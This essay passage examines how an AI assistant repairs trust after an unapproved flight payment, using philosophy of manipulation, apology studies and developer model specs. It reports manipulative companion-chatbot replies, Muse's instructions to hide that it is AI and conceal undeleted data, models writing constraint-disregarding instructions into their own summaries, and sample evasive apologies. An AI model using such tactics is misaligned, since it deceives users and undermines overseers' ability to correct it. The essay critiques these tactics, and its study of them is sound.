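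Explanations seem more useful when trust is already too low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts both relying on wrong advice and rejecting right advice, which comes closer than most research to measuring whether trust is calibrated. Giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low reduced wrongful rejections by 13 to 31 per cent and made final decisions 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and in one task it led people with low trust to reject more good advice. However, the explanations responded to low trust in general rather than to a particular breach.

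To track trust after an error, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 participants a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Each participant saw confidence scores, received an explanation of what the system could do, or had some control and a way to give feedback. With all three strategies, trust fell immediately and then recovered along the same curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The study had no group without a strategy, so it can't show whether any of them helped.

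Trust in the model recovered much more slowly than ratings of how reliable each answer was, and some participants said they still distrusted it at the end. A rating of one answer can recover as soon as that answer is right, but trust in the model has to reflect the earlier error too. After one error in 20 answers, a true error rate of about 20 per cent is still plausible. So although Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage the calibration of trust, the participants who remained wary may have been better calibrated than those who forgave the model.

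## When does repair become manipulation?

A provider that wants a wary user to rely on its assistant again can give her better evidence that the assistant is reliable, or it can look for words that make her less wary whatever the evidence. Words usually take less effort, and some experiments on apologies suggest that they work. Everyone who apologises chooses words for their effect to some extent, so doing this isn't wrong in itself. Whether this amounts to manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

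### Accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which relies on force or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys attempts to define manipulation.

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". But it is hard to decide what counts as bypassing. A definition that covers only hypnosis and subliminal messages misses guilt trips and most other everyday manipulation, while one that covers every non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview.

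Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, which includes lying but goes further. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. A manipulator tries to make another person's mental states fall short of one of these standards. On this account, an assistant that makes a user feel guilty for complaining about an unapproved payment is manipulating her, even if everything it tells her is true.

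*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. A message that a company has timed for the hour when a user is most tired fits this definition.

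Nagging is a problem for both accounts. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and may not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Noggle suggested in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. On this view, trickery and pressure both lead their target into a mistake.

Many definitions also assume that the manipulator intends the effect, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Michael Klenk's account avoids much of this difficulty. For Klenk, a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method shows that person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A provider fits this description if it chooses its replies to complaints only by how much trust they restore, even if nobody at the company wants to deceive anyone.

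### Three tests for a repair tactic

The philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that, in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation is often less important than identifying which feature of an influence is suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. These accounts suggest three such features to look for when an assistant tries to repair trust.

- Evidence: does the tactic tell the user anything about how reliable the assistant will be? Trust falls short of Noggle's kind of standard when it goes beyond what the evidence supports.
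- Disclosure: would the tactic still work if the user knew why the provider had chosen it? If it wouldn't, its effect depends on something hidden, as in the account by Susser and colleagues.
- Interest: whose interest does it serve? Barnhill's own definition of manipulation mentions influence that is typically not in the target's self-interest.

The table applies these tests to six tactics.

| Tactic | Evidence about future reliability | If the user knew why the provider chose it | Who benefits |
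|---|---|---|---|
| False denial | Misleading | It would stop working | The provider |
| Blaming outside causes | Useful if true and complete | It would work if chosen for accuracy, but not if chosen to calm her | Both, or only the provider |
| Displayed remorse | Almost none | It might still work as courtesy | Mostly the provider |
| Promise | Some, if something enforces it | It would work if enforced | Both, if the assistant keeps it |
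| Compensation | Little from a single refund | It would still work | The user, and perhaps the provider |
| Appeal tailored from stored knowledge | Depends on the content | It would work if tailored for clarity, but not if aimed at a weak moment | Either |

A false denial fails all three tests. It can raise trust while the user is unsure whether the assistant was at fault, but only by misleading the user about what happened.

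Blaming an outside cause is harder to judge, because the explanation can be true and still mislead. Suppose an assistant paid a bill without asking after software dropped the user's payment rule from a summary. With the rule restored, the model still paid without asking in 30 of 100 reruns. Telling her "Your rule was missing from the summary" would be accurate, but it would leave out what she most needs to know, which is that the model sometimes breaks the rule even when it has it. If she learned that the provider had chosen this partial explanation because it reassured people, it would no longer reassure her. Some users suspect evasion without being told. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 12 per cent of the comments from people who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or shifted blame.

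An assistant gives up nothing by expressing remorse, or by making a promise unless software enforces it or the provider loses something by breaking it. "I'll always ask before paying" may be very effective at restoring a user's trust if she doesn't know that nothing in the product has changed. "The software now blocks payments until you approve them" would restore her trust even if she knew that the provider hoped to keep her as a customer, because she could test whether it was true.

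Compensation is the most straightforward of the six. If the provider refunds the 640 euros for the Lisbon flight, she has her money back whatever its motives. A voucher towards her next booking is less generous than it looks, because she benefits only if she uses the assistant again. A refund that depended on leaving payments switched on would be worse, since it would pay her to take a risk she has no new evidence about. She could still read the terms and refuse, so this would be more a bad offer than a trick.

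An assistant with persistent memory can also tailor its appeal. It might use a stored note to explain the failure in terms she understands: "You write the day before the month, and I read it the other way round." Or it might use what she told it about her nerves before the conference: "You've got enough to worry about this week, so let me handle the bookings." Both use personal information, but the second takes advantage of her stress to get her to stop checking.

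### Where the tests disagree

A refund gives her little evidence about the next payment, but it would be strange to call it manipulative. The evidence test is meant for tactics used to get a user to rely on the assistant again. A provider that returns her money and leaves her free to switch payments off isn't asking her to rely on anything. Ordinary politeness can be acceptable for the same reason.

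The disclosure test doesn't rule out open pressure. Suppose an assistant asks a user every morning whether she'd like to turn payments back on. She knows exactly what it is doing and why, so the messages pass the disclosure test, but she may eventually agree just to stop them. They fail the evidence test because they give her no evidence that she can trust the assistant again.

The interest test can be wrong in both directions. A provider may pay for independent tests of its assistant purely to keep customers. If the tests are sound and it publishes all the results, users get good evidence and the selfish motive does them no harm. Another provider may have fixed a fault while a user still spends an hour a week checking $20 taxi bookings. A guilt trip that got her to stop would save her time, but it would still be manipulative.

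That kind of manipulation would benefit the user, and philosophers disagree about how wrong it is. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man manipulates a woman into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. This seems justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation if he could. A provider with a working fix can nearly always do that by showing the user the fix, so the benefit to her is a poor excuse for a guilt trip.

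The evidence test should therefore count most when a tactic is meant to get the user to rely on the assistant again. The disclosure test is a good check on tactics that only partly pass the evidence test, such as a selective explanation. The interest test is better for identifying suspicious tactics than for deciding whether they are manipulative.

### Does "I'm sorry" from software deceive?

Displays of remorse raise a separate problem, because an apology normally expresses remorse and an assistant may have none to express. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises the twelve features of the most serious kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology in his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*. The person apologising acknowledges the facts and the harm, accepts responsibility and has the standing to do so, names the moral principles at stake and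 holds them in common with the victim, and treats the victim as a moral agent. They also convey unconditional regret to the victim, commit to reform and redress, have sincere intentions, and feel appropriate emotions such as sorrow or guilt.

An assistant could meet some of these conditions after the Lisbon flight. With access to the log, it could state what happened and what the user lost, and its message would reach the user. The provider could offer redress through a refund and reform by changing the software. The model's standing to apologise is more doubtful, because if the product dropped the rule, the model is apologising for something another part of the system did. Nobody has shown that a model feels sorrow or sincerely intends to do better.

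Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology that falls short of it can still be an apology. Magnus and colleagues go further and argue that chatbots can't genuinely apologise at all. In their view, apologising means taking a stance towards someone, which requires first-person attitudes and the ability to change one's behaviour on purpose. They think a chatbot has neither and produces the words of an apology because people do.

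One of their examples shows how little an apology may depend on the facts. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and only then asked what the topic had been. A person who apologised after every complaint, without caring whether it was justified, would not be sincere either.

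Magnus and colleagues' argument is partly out of date. They wrote that chatbots lack the capacity for long-term relationships, partly because many of them kept nothing once the user closed the window and free versions lacked memory. Several major assistants now remember information between conversations. But they also argued that better performance after an apology wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a change of heart, and persistent memory doesn't change that.

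Someone could reply that users don't take a chatbot's words literally. Some philosophers think people treat its statements as make-believe assertions, which can still be useful, just as you can use Orion's belt to point out a star without believing there is a hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept this for statements, since pretending that a chatbot has told you when a museum opens may get you there on time. They don't accept it for apologies, because pretending that the chatbot is sorry only leads to more pretence about it.

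They allow an exception for apologies that carry information. If a system apologised more seriously for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, users could learn something from its apologies. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) give this role much more weight. Their review of the research describes an apology as a way to comfort the victim, reaffirm a standard of conduct and exchange information, which they think can help the victim calibrate trust. To apologise properly, an AI system has to be able to attribute the fault, explain it and adapt its future behaviour. It also has to detect the failure if nobody has reported it.

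In the review's main example, a waiter checking a phone spills coffee on a customer's book. The waiter apologises, promises to keep the phone away and offers to replace the book, but the apology is complete only when the waiter has done both. An assistant can easily write the same sentences, but if it can't change what it does next, its apology is incomplete.

### Courtesy, empathy and false feelings

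The best argument for letting an assistant say "I'm sorry" is that it is a courtesy that deceives hardly anyone. Callers who hear a recorded apology for a long wait don't conclude that the recording feels bad. Leaving out the apology could also seem rude, and a user who has just lost 640 euros may reasonably want the assistant to acknowledge the loss.

Many people do want empathy, including the participants in *Who's Sorry Now* who favoured an empathic apology after a biased answer. Yet about two thirds of the study's participants commented that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness. Those who saw chatbots as having less agency, a measure that included understanding how others feel, were more likely to choose the empathic apology. That would be surprising if such apologies worked only by convincing people that the software cared. However, the chatbot had not let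 these participants down personally.

Magnus and colleagues anticipate this argument. They respond that what people say about chatbots on reflection may differ from how they experience an apology during a conversation, and they cite research on computers as social actors. A user might say in a survey that software has no feelings and still find it awkward to reject a chatbot's apology.

Wording also matters. "I'm sorry about the flight" can pass as convention. "I feel terrible about what I did to you" is a claim about an inner state, which neither the user nor the provider can check. "I understand how frustrating this is" falls in between. Whether an apology passes as convention also depends on what users know about the speaker, and a provider can withhold that knowledge. According to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), under the internal instructions for Meta's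 agent Muse, it must never call itself "AI" in voice mode and must avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human. An apology from that voice is more likely to mislead than the same words from a program that users clearly know is a program.

The other argument against a warm apology is that it may lead to overtrust, a risk that Harland and colleagues discuss. If the apology makes a user feel that the assistant cares about her money, she may stop checking its payments, even though she can't judge from the apology's warmth how often the assistant pays without asking.

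A brief "I'm sorry" doesn't seem deceptive if the user knows she is dealing with software and the rest of the message is accurate. Claiming to have feelings is much harder to defend, because it gives her nothing she can use and works best on people who believe it.

### When the user ends up comforting the assistant

An assistant can also apologise too much. Few participants in *Who's Sorry Now* objected to this. Of the comments from people who rejected an empathic apology, 2.7 per cent called it too deferential or grovelling and 2.2 per cent complained of simulated or false emotions. But those apologies were only a sentence or two long, and grovelling has more serious problems than annoyance.

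Suppose the user complains about the flight and the assistant replies, "I've failed you. I don't deserve your trust. I completely understand if you never want to use me again." She wanted a refund and an explanation, but the polite response is to reassure the assistant that the mistake was minor. Once she has said that, she may find it harder to press for the refund or switch payments off.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described similar pressure in medicine in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A user who leaves payments on to avoid hurting the assistant's feelings is under much the same pressure, although the assistant may not have feelings.

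The closest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots say when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, holding a short conversation with each of six popular apps and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. These replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Some described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

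The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies deliberately, since a model could learn clinginess from fiction and role-play. But Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. The table shows what they did next, on average.

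| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A needy plea ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

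All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. The hint kept people there by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages in all five conditions, often to object. Guilt had no measurable effect, even after the needy plea. The researchers had expected this because guilt usually depends on a closer relationship than a single short conversation creates.

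Politeness seems to have kept people in the conversation, although guilt didn't. Among the people who wrote back after the needy plea, 54 per cent responded politely and about 21 per cent reacted negatively. One participant, after further pleas, told the chatbot "You have been more than enough" and then "You take care of yourself too". So a grovelling assistant could plausibly draw reassurance from users who feel no guilt. It is unknown whether months of shared history would add guilt to the politeness. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people found that tripling the length of the conversation, from 5 to 15 minutes, made no difference, but it tested only the hint, not the plea.

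A user who decides to switch off payments after a breach is also leaving, at least partly. Telling her "Before you do that, there's something about your Lisbon booking you should see" would use her curiosity the same way Jessie's hint does. If the booking has an urgent problem, the message is useful. If the assistant is only trying to keep her from reaching the settings, the message fails the evidence test, and it would also fail the disclosure test once she knew its purpose.

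Users' complaints may not reveal which of these tactics are manipulative. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with the app and rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The needy plea raised their stated intention to stop using the app from about 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, but the hint had no significant effect (43). A provider that removed every message users resented would therefore drop the needy plea but might keep the hint, which was more effective. The participants only imagined using the app, so real users might tolerate the hint less after falling for it several times.

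### Appeals built from what the assistant remembers

Jessie gave everyone in a group the same reply, but an assistant with months of notes could choose a different one for each user. Experiments suggest that tailoring can make messages more persuasive, though they have tested different kinds of tailoring. In one of two 2024 studies cited by De Freitas and colleagues, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities persuaded them more than unmatched ones did. In the other, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot respond to each participant's stated reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average.

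The chatbot in the second experiment tailored its evidence, and the facts it raised would still have counted against the theory if participants had known why it raised them. Matching a message to someone's personality changes how it comes across without giving them any better reason to accept it. Neither experiment tested trust in an assistant that had failed its user, so the effect of tailoring an apology is unknown.

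In *Who's Sorry Now*, people who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour were more likely to choose explanations. The paper suggests that a personal assistant could learn such preferences from its history with a user and adapt its apologies to them. It also warns that chatbots' tendency to agree with users could interfere with this, because a chatbot may give in when its apology is rejected, whereas a person may ask why or defend parts of it.

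Adapting the style of an apology seems harmless as long as every user gets the same facts. It becomes a problem when a user who likes warmth gets a warm apology that leaves out the cause of the mistake. She would be worse informed than other users because of what the assistant remembered about her.

TIME's October 2026 report on Muse shows how much information an assistant can collect to tailor its responses. Muse's internal instructions require it to update files every hour on its users and the people they mention, including people who don't use Muse. The files cover how people met, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Muse also infers goals that users haven't stated and records which prompts work on them. An example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

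A stored note about the best time to contact a user can be harmless. If she reads her messages late in the evening, a reminder at 10 pm is more useful than one at noon. But if she agrees to more at that hour because she is tired, the assistant could use the same note to decide when to ask for its payment access back. She can't tell the difference unless she knows why the assistant chose that time.

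TIME also reports that Muse agents pass on lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, with identifying details removed. A way of winning back one user could then spread to others. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It said the lessons improve the overall product and don't pass directly between users' machines. It also said users control how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta has said it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. TIME describes no case in which Muse used these files to regain trust after a failure.

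Users can open many of the files and instructions themselves, which is more than most providers offer. Whether the influence is hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense depends on how easily users could become aware of it. Someone who knows about Muse's file browser could find the note about nudges in a few minutes, but TIME doubts that most users know about the browser.

When a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat. Under its instructions, Muse must not mention this or present it as something it "failed to erase". A user who asks for a deletion after a privacy breach would therefore feel more secure than she should. The omission fails the evidence test because it hides the fact she needs, and it fails the disclosure test because she would presumably delete the message if she knew.

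### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

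The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines break each prohibition into conditions that must all be met. The Commission describes them as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Most repair tactics would not meet the threshold of significant harm. Suppose the assistant falsely denies paying for the Lisbon flight, and the user believes it and leaves payments on. The denial is deceptive, and it may well have changed her decision. But she lost the 640 euros before the denial, so the denial can't have caused that loss. Only harm that results from leaving payments on counts, and an unwanted 85-euro train ticket probably isn't significant. A grovelling apology that leads her to spend ten minutes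 reassuring the assistant is even further below the threshold.

Some cases could meet the threshold of significant harm in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. If an assistant with access to a user's savings hid an unauthorised transfer, and the user then left its access in place and lost most of the money, the harm would be hard to dismiss as insignificant. The prohibition also covers harm to groups, so a tactic that cost each of a million users a small sum might raise the harder question of whether small losses add up to significant harm. Other rules, such as EU consumer law on misleading commercial practices, may apply to conduct that Article 5 doesn't cover.

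The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment responds to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither prohibition concerns an assistant that talks a user out of switching off its access to her card.

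## What should the assistant say and do?

The EU's ban rules out very few of the replies a provider might choose after its assistant has spent a user's money without asking. The best remaining reply depends on what the user has to do next. She may have only a few hours to cancel the Lisbon flight, if the airline allows it. After that, she has to decide which tasks the assistant can do without her checking. The steps below are roughly in order of urgency.

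1. Stop and limit the damage. The assistant pauses anything that could repeat the failure, such as the hotel booking for the same trip. It doesn't cancel the flight on its own initiative, because that would be another expensive step she hasn't approved.
2. Tell the user before she asks. If she hears about the payment within minutes, she may still be able to reverse it. People also rated the chatbot Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when somebody else corrected it.
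3. Say what happened and what it affected. "There was a problem with your booking" doesn't tell her that she is 640 euros poorer, or that the assistant has already sent her arrival time to the conference organisers.
4. Separate what the log shows from guesses about the cause. If the assistant gives her an invented cause, she may fix the wrong thing and believe she is safe.
5. Undo the damage or compensate for it, with her approval. The deadline for a refund can pass while someone is still looking for the cause, so the claim shouldn't wait for a full explanation.
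6. Change something she can check. An apology costs the assistant nothing, so it gives her little reason to expect different behaviour. A payment block that she can test gives her a much better one.
7. Offer narrower permissions. These limit her losses even if the repair fails. Axios reports that Muse's users can grant read access without write access, so an assistant could keep looking up travel dates in her email but lose the power to send any.
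8. State the risk that remains. Otherwise a prompt and helpful reply could itself lead to overtrust.
9. Leave the decision about further reliance to her. It is her money, and she knows best what a second failure would cost her. If she does nothing, payments stay off, and the assistant doesn't keep asking.

Most of this fits into one message of five or six sentences. But the assistant should check the log before admitting anything, because the user may have approved the flight and forgotten.

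A shorter script shows what can go wrong without that check. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) tested a script that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the error, reassure the user and continue, in a tone that suited the task. Other copies of the model graded the replies, which earned 76.7 per cent of the available marks with the script and 48.9 per cent without it. Marks for giving an explanation rose from 20 to 60 per cent with the script.

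Those figures come from eight conversations with no human participants. More importantly, the researchers told Claude "I don't think that is right" whether or not it had made a mistake, so a reply could score points for identifying and explaining an error that didn't exist. The script also puts reassurance second, but after an unapproved payment the assistant has no basis for reassuring the user until something has changed.

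### Four replies about the flight

The table gives a reply for each of the three versions of the Lisbon story, and a fourth for when the assistant has already told the user, wrongly, that she approved the flight herself. All four assume that the model can read its own log and that the product can switch payments off.

| What went wrong | A good reply | A tempting reply | The fault in the tempting reply |
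|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the date | "You said yes to a flight on '5/6', and I booked 6 May. Your other messages put the day first, so I think you meant 5 June. The ticket cost €640 and is non-refundable. Shall I ask what a change of date would cost? I've saved a note on how you write dates, which you can read in your settings. I could still misread one, so please check the date before you approve a booking." | "Sorry about the mix-up! Dates like 5/6 are ambiguous, so it's best to write out the month." | The advice is sound, but it blames her for an ambiguity that the assistant should have asked about. She still has the wrong flight. |
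| The assistant ignored a rule it could read | "I paid €640 for a Lisbon flight without your approval. Your rule to ask first was in the text I was working from. My notes also mention that the fare was about to expire, which may be why I went ahead. Reminding me of the rule probably won't prevent this, so payments are now off. Shall I ask the airline for a refund?" | "I'm so sorry, I lost track of your instruction. It won't happen again." | It passes off a broken rule as a lapse of memory, and nothing enforces the promise. |
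| The product lost the rule | "I paid €640 for a Lisbon flight without your approval. You told me in January to ask first, but that rule isn't in the summary I was working from. That is probably why I didn't ask. I've saved it again, and you can check the wording in your settings. I might still miss it, so payments are off until you decide otherwise. Shall I ask the airline for a refund?" | "I let a cheap fare get the better of me. I'll be more careful from now on." | It invents a motive, and more care won't bring back a rule that the model can't read. |
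| The assistant made a false statement | "Yesterday I told you that you had approved the Lisbon flight. That was false. The log shows no approval, and it shows that I answered without checking. If you've told your bank that you approved the payment, I can draft a correction for you to send." | "To clarify my earlier message, the flight matched the travel plans you gave me." | It changes the subject and never withdraws the false statement. |

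Any of the good replies could open with a brief "I'm sorry." In these replies, the assistant doesn't ask her to forgive it or keep using it.

The honest reply about the ignored rule will probably restore less trust than the tempting one. If the model would make the same choice again, that is the right result, because she should trust it less with payments and the honest reply gives her the reason.

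The assistant should correct the false statement separately, even if it has since admitted to the payment. The user may have acted on the statement, for example by telling her bank not to dispute the charge. The product may also have saved "user approved the Lisbon flight" as a fact about her. The assistant should find that note and ask her to confirm that it is wrong, or it could repeat the false statement in the autumn.

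### A month later

Suppose she turns payments back on in April, with a screen on which she has to approve each one. In May she asks for a flight to Vienna, and the breach is on record. The assistant could say:

"I've found a flight to Vienna on Thursday 18 June for €210. I haven't paid. In April I bought your Lisbon flight without asking, so this payment will go through only if you approve it on the next screen. The ticket is non-refundable, and the fare ends tonight. Do you want it?"

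The sentence about April explains why the screen is there and gives her a reason to read it. It comes just before she decides, when a reminder seems to have the most influence. It doesn't repeat the apology, because she has already heard it and Uber's repeated apologies lost their effect.

The assistant should not say "I've worked hard to earn back your trust since April," because it has done no such work. Only the approval screen has changed, and the claim could lead her to read that screen less carefully.

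She doesn't need to hear about April when she asks for a restaurant. OpenAI sets a similar limit in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. It shouldn't mention a user's complaint about an assistant in such a draft either.

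Now suppose she answers, "Just book it, I'm in a meeting." She has seen the date and the price, so her answer approves the Vienna flight, but it is less clear whether it also cancels her January rule. In *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the same document in which a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Ordering the cake without comment would ignore the earlier request, while flatly refusing would give it too much weight. OpenAI would have the model ask whether the user intends an exception or would like to wait.

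The assistant has already asked about the flight, so it can go ahead, but the exception covers only that ticket. KIberblick reports that OpenAI doesn't want a model to turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. The assistant should therefore ask again before the next purchase. After several purchases, she will know why the screen is there, and the assistant can drop the reminder but keep the screen.

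### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published its current guidance for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*, in 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" as an ethically mature adult would, but that this doesn't require "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Their reasons mostly concern Claude itself. They think fear distorts judgement, so a person who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than one who is more secure.

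Users benefit too, because they don't have to comfort a grovelling assistant. Askell and Carlsmith also set a high bar for expressing feelings in professional settings and warn that a model could do harm by overclaiming them. The good replies in the table would meet that standard.

Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should "try to learn and grow" from its mistakes, but they also note that it "can lack persistent memory". Their passage on mistakes doesn't explain where a lesson would be stored. If an assistant says "I've learned from this", the claim is false unless somebody has saved a note, changed the software or retrained the model.

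OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and two of them apply directly to the flight. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that met this standard would distinguish what is in the log from what it is guessing.

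The other is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. An assistant could use this as an excuse, arguing that buying the ticket served the user's intent because she wanted to get to Lisbon cheaply and the fare was about to expire.

OpenAI anticipates that argument in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model may consider what the user would want on reflection and raise it with her, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". By this standard, the payment was a breach even if she would have agreed to it.

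The October revision also requires the assistant to get explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user far more than her request implies. Buying a non-refundable ticket when asked to arrange some travel seems to qualify. However, OpenAI moved this principle from the top level of authority, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but mentions Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

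The lower level may matter for an assistant with persistent memory. It is reasonable in itself, because users should be able to authorise payments in advance. But a mistaken note that the user allows automatic payments could now appear to remove the protection. Chen and colleagues found that such notes are a real risk.

OpenAI's new rules on memory address part of this problem. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model should carry earlier corrections forward so that users don't have to repeat them, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It also mustn't make unsupported claims about what the product has stored, deleted or forgotten. A model following this last rule wouldn't say "I've forgotten that" when it had only hidden a note.

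But a model can keep applying a correction only if the product still supplies it. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user "may not be aware of this truncation". That passage describes the fault that caused the payment rule to be lost, but it doesn't ask the model to warn her about it.

The 2025 version also gives the assistant's own messages no authority as instructions, and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the revision. The assistant's promise "I'll always ask first" therefore doesn't bind the model later, but a user's instruction "Ask me before you pay" does. So after a breach, the assistant should ask the user to state or confirm the rule, and save the user's words instead of its own promise.

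OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. So a user can compare a reply with the published guidance, but she can't rely on the guidance to predict what the assistant will do with her card.

### What only the provider can do

Even an assistant that follows all of this guidance may be unable to find out whether the same failure has happened to anyone else. But the provider can search its records for other payments made without approval. It can also test a suspected cause by rerunning the booking in a simulation.

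Such a rerun is informative only if the model treats a simulated purchase like a real one. OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. According to 日本時事新聞, the aim is consistent behaviour across training, testing and real use, so that safety measurements are meaningful.

The provider also needs to inspect what its models write for their own later use. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, all involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to its own compaction summaries, including instructions to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

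*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) covers the same incidents, and its title would be a very bad rule for an assistant that has broken a user's trust. If something like this happened in a product, the user would see a series of reassuring replies but could not read the instruction behind them.

Once the provider has found the cause, it has to change the software or the model and then repeat the test that exposed the failure. Until then, the assistant can say that it has reported the problem, if it has. It shouldn't say that engineers are working on a fix unless the provider has told it that.

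Refunds are also the provider's responsibility. If the provider has authorised the assistant to pay refunds up to some amount, it can offer one immediately. Otherwise it should file the claim and give the user a reference number and a date by which she will get an answer. It shouldn't tell her that she'll get her money back, because that would be another promise it can't keep by itself.

The provider also has to notify other users. If its software dropped a payment rule from one summary, it has probably dropped rules from others, and most of those users won't have noticed because nothing has gone wrong yet. The provider could write to everyone whose conversations the software summarised in the same period. It should describe the fault, give the dates, explain how users can check whether their rules are still there, and say whether the fault continues.

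The assistant doesn't need to understand the cause of a failure before telling the user about it. Under its new policy on model misbehaviour, OpenAI intends to publish reports sooner, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated the behavior". It called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model*. But these are public reports about models, and a user whose payment rule has vanished may never read one, so the assistant should tell her directly.

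### Too many messages, too many approvals

Users don't want all nine steps after every spelling mistake. An assistant that handles 200 small tasks a week and makes mistakes in 3 per cent of them would send six admissions of error a week. Its user would soon stop reading them and might miss the one about the 640 euros.

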